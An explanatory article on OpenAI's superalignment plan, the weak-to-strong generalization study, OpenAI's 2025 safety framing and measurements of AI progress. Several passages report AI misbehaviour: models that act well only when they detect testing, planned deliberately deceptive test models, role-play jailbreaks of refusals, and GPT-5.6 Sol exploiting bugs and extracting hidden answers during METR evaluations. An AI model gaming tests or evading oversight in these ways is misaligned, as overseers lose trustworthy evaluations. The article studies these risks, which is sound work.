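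In July 2023, Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan pointed out that traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance of success at 15%. Leike replied that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be much harder than succeeding eventually.

Leike was confident even though he told Filan that a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely". He did not know how fast it would be, but he compared it to AI systems for playing Go, Dota and StarCraft that had improved a lot from week to week. His answer to the danger was automated alignment researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

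He also gave reasons to expect some time between a useful research system and a much stronger one. Developers do not start large training runs every week, and each run usually takes a few months, so they could use the existing system for alignment research in the meantime. He also argued that alignment would gain more from automation than work on making AI more capable, because far fewer people worked on alignment and the same amount of automated labor would expand it by a larger proportion. That argument assumes developers would divide the labor roughly equally, but they have strong commercial reasons to use more of it to build better products.

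Leike's plan could therefore still work in a fast takeoff that began after OpenAI had trustworthy automated researchers, but it would help much less if the jump came before then. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Under Leike's plan, one reason is that a slower takeoff allows more time to build and test the automated researchers.

### The Superalignment team

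On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a new team, led by Leike and Sutskever, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody had a way to control it.

OpenAI still planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, run many copies of it, and use them to align stronger systems. To do this, it needed a way to train models on tasks that people cannot evaluate, and ways to check the result, including automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods detected them.

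Leike told Filan that the team would not train a deceptive model to do anything truly dangerous, such as copying itself out of the company. It might train a model to trick a person into saying a certain phrase, or to run a harmless command when nobody seemed to be watching. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking the owner's hand. The team would learn how hard it was to train a model to deceive people convincingly, and the model would not be able to do real damage.

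Leike gave a rough timetable, which left about two years for the main research problems:

| Date | What the team should have |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A good idea of which methods could align an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do |
| Mid-2026 | A mostly finished automated researcher, if models were capable enough |
| Mid-2027 | The core technical problems of aligning superintelligence solved |

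The schedule allowed for uncertainty about the pace of AI. Leike chose four years because the goal seemed achievable and a solution would still come in time if AI progressed very fast. His team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it too weak to help much. If models were still too weak in 2027, he reasoned, the team would miss its target, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to come sooner, the team would have to change its plan.

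In 2023, OpenAI explained in a footnote that it focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was very uncertain how quickly the technology would develop over the next few years. It wanted methods for "a much more capable system", which would be useful whether such a system arrived gradually or suddenly. In 2022, OpenAI had planned around a somewhat continuous transition and treated a jump in capability as an exception that might make its plan fail.

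Even without a jump, OpenAI expected RLHF to fail once people could no longer reliably supervise the models. Another footnote listed two more assumptions that might stop holding, including that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A slight improvement might let a model tell when developers are testing it. It could then behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, so its test scores would follow a smooth trend even though developers could learn far less from them.

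The other assumption was that models generalize favorably, meaning that good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. Leike told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid depending on this by having developers check a random sample of a model's work, so that the checked tasks would be typical of the unchecked ones. But random checks are not enough if people cannot judge the sampled work. So the team started studying whether a model that people had supervised only on easy tasks would also do what they wanted on hard ones.

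Leike had mixed evidence on whether trained behavior carries over to new situations. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions almost entirely in English, yet it also followed them in other languages. ChatGPT's training to refuse harmful requests generalized less well, because people could get around it by asking the model to play a role. Leike did not know why one behavior generalized better than the other, and he did not think anyone else did either.

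OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Leike explained that the total included what the company had already ordered as well as what it had access to. He thought the 20% might be more than all other investment in alignment combined. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power later quadrupled, the team's share would fall to 5%. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how it would divide the promised computing power between the four years.

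*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the money and attention but was deeply skeptical of the plan, arguing that it might make the hard parts of alignment harder. Filan pressed Leike on a related problem. An automated alignment researcher would have to be smart and creative, make plans and understand misalignment very well. If OpenAI could already align such a system, it was not obvious which problems would be left for it to solve.

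Leike replied that developers could give the system small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own. This might make it less capable than a system that worked on whole projects, but he thought OpenAI could accept that because the automated researcher did not have to compete with other products. Filan doubted that small tasks would be enough to automate 99.9% of the research, because deciding what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty. Leike agreed about the difficulty but thought developers could include the broader goals in the system's instructions and have people judge each suggested direction.

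### Weak models as teachers of strong ones

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which tested how far a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model. Nobody could test this directly with human supervisors, because no model was generally smarter than people, so the researchers had a small language model supervise a large one. If the large model only copied the small one, it would repeat all of its mistakes. The researchers hoped instead that the large model already knew how to do the task and needed the small one only to show it which task to do.

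They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it answer new questions. Some of its answers were wrong. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do the task with good supervision. They called this the strong ceiling.

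They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 72% and the strong ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

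The researchers used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested these models on 22 sets of language questions, on finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Reward models do the last task, so it is the closest of the three to how OpenAI aligned its products.

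| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Method that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes more than 40% when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
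| Predicting preferred answers | About 10%; almost never more than 20% | Extra training without labels |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues found encouraging because ordinary training didn't require it. But the results were worst on the task that matters most for RLHF, and they concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

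The chess results are the most direct evidence on whether small steps help. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap. The researchers then tried "bootstrapping" with two intermediate models. The small model trained a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one, which trained the largest. This recovered much more of the gap than one big step, especially for the largest students. It is a small-scale version of Leike's plan to have each generation of AI help align the next, and supports his preference for gradual progress.

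In early experiments on the other two tasks, bootstrapping helped only a little with language questions and not at all with predicting preferred answers. The PGR on these tasks had stayed about the same or risen as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so there was less for smaller steps to improve. Keeping steps small may help with some tasks, but Burns and colleagues did not think it would be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

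On language questions, letting the student disagree with its supervisor helped more. The researchers changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it did not help on some sets of questions. It also works only if the student's own first guess is usually better than its supervisor's. If a superhuman model were confidently wrong about what people want, encouraging it to overrule them would make things worse.

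Training for too long also hurt the students. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy their supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before they had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on language questions and about 5 on predicting preferred answers. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people cannot evaluate.

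A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. It derived limits on how much the student can improve, which depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The supervisor needs to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The student should not train so long that it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Good human supervision is therefore still needed when the gap between supervisor and student is large.

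Burns and colleagues described two important differences between their experiment and the real problem. One is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. It could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' judgments, including the wrong ones. The student models in the experiment may not have been as good at imitating a small language model, so they may have avoided this failure more easily than a future model would.

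The other difference is that people can do all the tasks. The student models' training text included examples of people doing similar things, which may have made it easy for the weak supervisor to bring out abilities that were already there. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human writing in the same way and might be harder to bring out.

The experiment also left out the kinds of change that were the main worries in 2022. The gap between the models was very large but involved no paradigm shift, since they all had the same general design and had learned from the same text. The researchers measured whether the student models gave correct answers, but not whether they would try to deceive a supervisor. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike making a related point about later progress in alignment. He said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were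 not yet really superhuman.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the team's planned four years, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors and that it had never come close to receiving the promised 20%.

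## What did OpenAI say in 2025, and was the view new?

In its March 2025 page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it had stopped seeing AGI as a sudden event and now saw it as a continuous path, but it did not say when its view had changed. Altman had called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in February 2023, so the view was at least two years old. OpenAI's account of its past was newer, especially its claim that it had been cautious about GPT-2 because it thought of AGI as a sudden event. A former policy lead who had worked on the GPT-2 release denied that this was the reason.

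### Two worlds, two kinds of caution

OpenAI presented the old and new views as two possible worlds. In the discontinuous world, the system that matters comes later and all at once, so a developer can only practice for it by treating weaker models as if they were dangerous. In the continuous world, the next system will resemble the current one, so the developer can make it safer by studying how people use and misuse current systems. OpenAI concluded that in this world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

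The two views can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a company has a slightly better chatbot and does not know how people will abuse it. On the old view, holding it back is good practice and mostly costs revenue. On the new view, holding it back also deprives the company of knowledge it needs for the next model, and the public later faces a bigger step. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected a jump thought it was bad for AGI safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

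Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought this misdescribed the disagreement. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Those effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, so someone who expects perfectly smooth progress can still think the release did harm by starting a race.

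"Discontinuous" can refer to a jump in capability, a fast takeoff, a breakdown of safety methods or a shock to the public. OpenAI was clear about capability and public shock. It wrote that models had been "growing in usefulness steadily over the years", which let people experience improvements in small steps. It did not estimate how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it, and it said it was unsure whether its safety methods would keep working.

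### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models or different training methods were "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training paradigms. This is a milder form of the warning in its 2022 alignment plan about jumps and paradigm shifts.

The reservation already applied when OpenAI published it, because the company was then "navigating the new paradigm" of chain-of-thought models, also called reasoning models. By OpenAI's own standard, its lessons from older models such as GPT-4 were not definitive for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI planned to learn about these models in the same way, from real-world use.

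OpenAI also expected that some future models might carry risks that were unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It named several things it might do with such a model:

- test it in secure, controlled settings
- deploy it only in constrained environments
- limit it to trusted users
- release tools or technologies that the model had developed, but not the model itself

Under the last option, a company might publish a new drug but keep the model that designed it private. OpenAI did not explain how it would decide that a risk had become unacceptable, and referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The list also covers risks other than misuse by customers. As written, it would allow OpenAI to keep using a model it suspected of being misaligned, as long as safeguards were in place.

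These options make the page less of a case for general release than some of its critics suggested. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, observed that OpenAI did not mention "staged deployment", in which a small group tries a model before a larger one does, but limiting a model to trusted users is a similar idea. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be giving up on mathematical proofs of safety in favor of testing. OpenAI wrote that it would learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and it hoped that future AI would make formal verification, which proves that software behaves as specified, practical on a large scale.

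OpenAI believed that developers could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but said this was "not yet proven" and that later evidence could change its approach. It ended the page by saying it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

### The same view in February 2023

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote and OpenAI published in February 2023, contains most of the continuous view. Altman wanted OpenAI to deploy less powerful systems first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which a developer has no chance to correct a mistake. He thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

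| Subject | February 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI | A point along "the continuum of intelligence" | One point in a series of systems "of increasing usefulness" |
| Reasons to release early systems | Learn from use, give society time, spread the benefits, avoid having only one chance | Learn from use, give society time, spread the benefits |
| Timelines | Many at OpenAI think short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest | AGI's transformative impact should start within a few years |
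| Takeoff | Slower is easier to make safe; the final stages will probably be quick | Not mentioned |
| Limits on release | OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted | Secure testing, trusted users or release of a model's products alone |
| Slowing down | Developers will probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical points | Not mentioned |
| Outside checks | Independent audits before release; possibly review before training and limits on the growth of computing power | External testing, published research, voluntary commitments and support for government expertise |
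| GPT-2 | Not mentioned | An example of caution under the old view |

Both texts describe a continuum, but they connect it to deployment differently. In 2023, Altman mostly described a gradual transition as a goal and releasing models as a way to reach it. In 2025, OpenAI treated steady progress as a fact about AI that made releasing models useful for safety.

The biggest omission from the 2025 page is takeoff. Altman had written earlier that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition started slowly, he expected it "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". A fast final stage is consistent with a continuum, but someone who read only the 2025 page could easily assume that continuous progress would also be slow.

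OpenAI also left out Altman's argument for short timelines. He reported that many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and take off slowly, partly because a shorter wait would leave less of a "compute overhang", the computing power that already exists when someone finds out how to use it for AGI. Suppose one copy of an AGI needs 1,000 chips. If researchers discover how to build it when the world has 10,000 suitable chips, they can run ten copies. If the discovery comes ten years later and the supply of chips has doubled every year, they can run about 10,000 copies almost at once.

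Altman's other reason was that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. Critics answered that ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines while intensifying competition, which would remove this benefit. Within a year of the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips. If he succeeded, the chip supply would grow much faster, and so might the overhang he had hoped to avoid. The overhang would be smaller if developers used the new chips for training as soon as they arrived, because capability would then rise with the supply.

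Altman's reservation about releasing models in 2023 was broader than OpenAI's in 2025. He named three harms that could outweigh the benefits of deployment: empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. The risk of accelerating a race can be a reason not to release even a well-behaved model. In 2025, OpenAI wrote about risks from the model itself and did not mention a race between developers, though it gave more detail about how it might restrict a dangerous model.

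OpenAI also wrote differently about caution. In 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and would need to be more cautious in its decisions than many users would like. He wanted to act as if the risks were existential. In 2025, OpenAI still wrote that more powerful systems needed more safety measures, but its main example of unusual caution was its handling of GPT-2, which it attributed to a view it had since given up.

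Even before Altman's essay, OpenAI had argued that deploying models teaches it about safety. It began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. Roughly two years later, in a post on language model safety and misuse, it concluded that deployment had taught it far more about both than research alone could have. Misuse had often differed from what OpenAI feared most. This argument did not depend on how AGI would arrive, but in its August 2022 alignment plan, OpenAI also expected a "somewhat continuous" transition to AGI.

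The press nevertheless treated the view as new in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* described a significant revision, and Nolan listed iterative deployment as one of two new ideas in the post. OpenAI had not claimed that either idea was new that month, but it contrasted what "we used to view" with what "we now view" without giving dates, so readers could easily think the change was recent.

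### GPT-2 and the old view

OpenAI softened its description of GPT-2 within days of publishing the page. Mowshowitz quoted an earlier version that was harsher about the company's past caution.

| Earlier wording, as Mowshowitz quoted it | Later wording |
|---|---|
| "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| The discontinuous view "leads to" treating current systems with this caution | "safety lessons come from" treating them with this caution |
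| "when we didn't release the model" | "when we initially didn't release the model" |

News reports help date the edit. On Wednesday, 5 March, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the passage on X, using the word "disproportionate". OpenAI had published the page earlier that week, according to TechCrunch. TechCrunch's report on his criticism, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, already quotes the phrase "safety lessons come from". On 7 March, Nolan quoted the sentence with "outsized".

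"Disproportionate" implies that the caution was more than GPT-2 deserved. "Outsized" is a little less critical, and the new phrase about safety lessons gives the caution a purpose. "Initially" corrects the impression that OpenAI never released the model. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to Brundage. But it also made small changes to an unrelated passage about inequality and social tensions, so the edits may have been part of a general revision. OpenAI kept the claim that mattered most to Brundage, that it had withheld GPT-2 because it saw AGI as discontinuous.

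Brundage was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said "none of it" was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also wrote that many security experts thanked OpenAI at the time for its caution.

The 2019 documents mostly support him. The announcement did not mention AGI, and OpenAI used what it had learned from the smaller versions when it decided to publish the full model. This is very close to what it later called learning from the current system.

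Brundage's account makes the release sound more planned than it was at first, since OpenAI did not introduce the term "staged release" until three months after the announcement. The best evidence for OpenAI's 2025 account is that the company hoped GPT-2 would become a case study. That hope shows OpenAI was partly practicing for stronger systems, but not that anyone expected those systems to arrive suddenly.

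Brundage knew the reasons he and his colleagues had discussed, but he could not know what every leader at OpenAI privately believed. Some of them had taken seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive suddenly, including Sutskever, who wrote in 2017 about waking up to AGI. OpenAI's account is therefore possible, but no known document from 2019 connects the idea of a sudden arrival to GPT-2.

The dispute is also about how to judge caution in hindsight. Brundage thought that releasing GPT-2 immediately would probably have been fine, but that this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. Much of the evidence that the model was fairly harmless emerged while OpenAI held back the larger versions. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is safe "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". OpenAI could only partly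 do this with GPT-2, because it could keep the larger versions private if the smaller ones caused trouble, but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

Brundage worried most about the effect on later decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless people had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Leike had taken the opposite position in 2022, while at OpenAI, writing that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

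The 2025 page as a whole does not adopt the rule Brundage feared. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it wanted to develop safeguards even for risks that were far from causing harm. But the GPT-2 passage weighs against acting early, because its one example of doing so on uncertain evidence is a decision that OpenAI attributes to an outdated view. Employees could therefore cite the page either to delay a release or to go ahead with it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

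### What Altman said about speed in 2025

Altman was more definite about the pace of AI on his blog than OpenAI was on its safety page. He wrote in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post, that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also predicted, in the passage quoted by Windows Central, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. TIME reported that OpenAI was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence.

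Much of this agrees with the March page. Altman repeated that "iteratively putting great tools in the hands of people" leads to good and widely shared results. His confidence also fits the continuous view better than his 2015 view that researchers might be "one algorithm away" from matching human intelligence. If OpenAI already knew how to build AGI, it was not waiting for a missing idea that could cause a sudden jump. When people speculated that OpenAI was about to release AGI, Altman told his followers on X to "cut your expectations 100x", as The Decoder reported.

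Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, AGI could develop gradually and still have an official arrival date. According to The Decoder, which cited reporting by The Information, the contract defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks and generates at least $100 billion in profit. A system could earn that much only after many people had used it, so it could not meet this definition overnight in a laboratory. But the companies would still have to agree on when a system had met it.

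In June 2025, three months after the safety page, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He thought the change was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He wrote that people still died of disease and most did not talk to AI all day, even though OpenAI had built systems that were smarter than people in many ways. He was describing a takeoff that had begun without an obvious break, as the continuous view would predict.

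He also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, although a traveler might cross it without noticing. The image fits a gradual process with no visible threshold, but it also suggests that there is no way back, which is harder to reconcile with a policy of learning from each release and changing course when necessary. Fortune (2025) interpreted the boundary as the point where AI begins to improve itself and wrote that new research suggested Altman might be right.

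If takeoff had started, the most important question was how long it would last, which OpenAI had not addressed in March. Suppose it takes six months to release a model, study how people use it and apply the lessons to the next one. A takeoff lasting ten years leaves time for 20 such rounds, but one lasting a year leaves time for only two, even if progress is equally continuous in both. In 2023, Altman had expected the final stages to be quick, which would leave time for the fewest rounds when the systems were most powerful.

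Altman also sounded more certain in his essay than OpenAI had on its safety page about which methods would lead to superintelligence. He wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, a later reasoning model, would take OpenAI very far. If he was right, future systems might resemble current ones enough for most safety lessons to carry over. In March, OpenAI had warned that those lessons were not definitive for new training paradigms. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views but thought he was trying to reassure readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

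## Has AI progress in fact been continuous?

Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly smoothly since 2023, so OpenAI's 2025 description fits the overall trend. But progress on one leading index became more than twice as fast after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and progress may have sped up again since then inside at least one company. Individual abilities have often appeared abruptly. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

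### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can rarely track AI progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, then puts all the models on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scores 130 by definition, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

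Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting models that reason before answering and another to the record-setting models that don't. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Epoch's trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
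| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 |

All 13 record-setting reasoning models that Epoch used are within 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress, of the second line. A line usually passes close to the points it was fitted to, so GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched two days after Epoch collected its data, is a better test. Extending the line to the launch date gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch later scored Astra at 167, about six weeks ahead of the line.

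OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If he is right, AGI arrived almost exactly on trend.

The clearest break in the index came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They scored 135.8 and 136.6, while the trend line for older models was at 132.6. The better one was about eight months ahead at the old pace, but still within the range expected for an ordinary model under Epoch's trend line. The full o1, released in December, scored above that range and was more than a year ahead of the old line.

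AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous pace, and o1's jump was much smaller than that. But the entire rise from GPT-4 to Astra equals only six or seven years of progress at that pace, so no release in this period could have qualified. The threshold is suitable for ships and explosives but too coarse for a trend that began in 2023.

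A more basic weakness is that the index's points are not natural units like miles or tons. Going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160, so a line that is straight on this scale could bend on another. The index is good evidence that no model leapt far ahead of its predecessors on the tests Epoch uses, but weaker evidence about whether capability in some deeper sense grows at a constant rate.

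Epoch is also unsure when progress sped up. An earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It used some scores from before 2023, and Epoch considers those scores very uncertain.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch compared eight kinds of curve on the ECI, a mathematics index, a set of programming puzzles called WeirdML, and METR's time horizons. It fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted later ones. On every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of lines with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

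A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. Models get only five attempts at each of its puzzles and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

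### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since an experienced colleague who knew the project would be faster.

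In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, GPT-5 of three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 of more than five hours. METR's doubling times depend heavily on the starting year:

| Period | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 4 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
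| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

Horizons that double at a steady rate are continuous in the forecasters' sense, even at the fastest of these rates. But if a developer needs six months to learn from a release, the horizon would grow about fourfold in that time at the fastest rate.

The recent figures are much less certain than the long-run trend. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent models by up to a quarter.

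The tasks were also becoming too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

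Cheating can also distort the measured horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting bugs more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended so much on how METR treated these attempts that a jump in the score might have come from better cheating.

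In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR found in January, but the tasks are different, so the comparison does not show that progress slowed.

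### Faster inside the companies, slower at work

Public scores can fail to reflect progress inside a company. METR examined Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's model scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained most of the change.

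The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. He thought the unreleased models ruled out that reading. Outsiders cannot fully check the explanation because, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

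OpenAI's own figures show a smaller change. Progress on its internal version of the ECI has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic set only one of Epoch's 13 records, while OpenAI set ten, so part of Anthropic's faster pace may be catching up, which would not speed up progress at the frontier.

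Records of everyday work suggest much lower ability than the tests do. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains, but they suggest the agents have even odds of completing tasks that take a person a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's test tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between the two is growing. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks are now harder, the figures understate progress.

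### A jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on games it has never seen, without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

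Beside the same models' scores on Epoch's index, the rise looks less mysterious:

| Model | ARC Prize's result in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 167 |

Any test whose tasks are about equally hard can behave this way. In the statistical model that Epoch used for its mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty:

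chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

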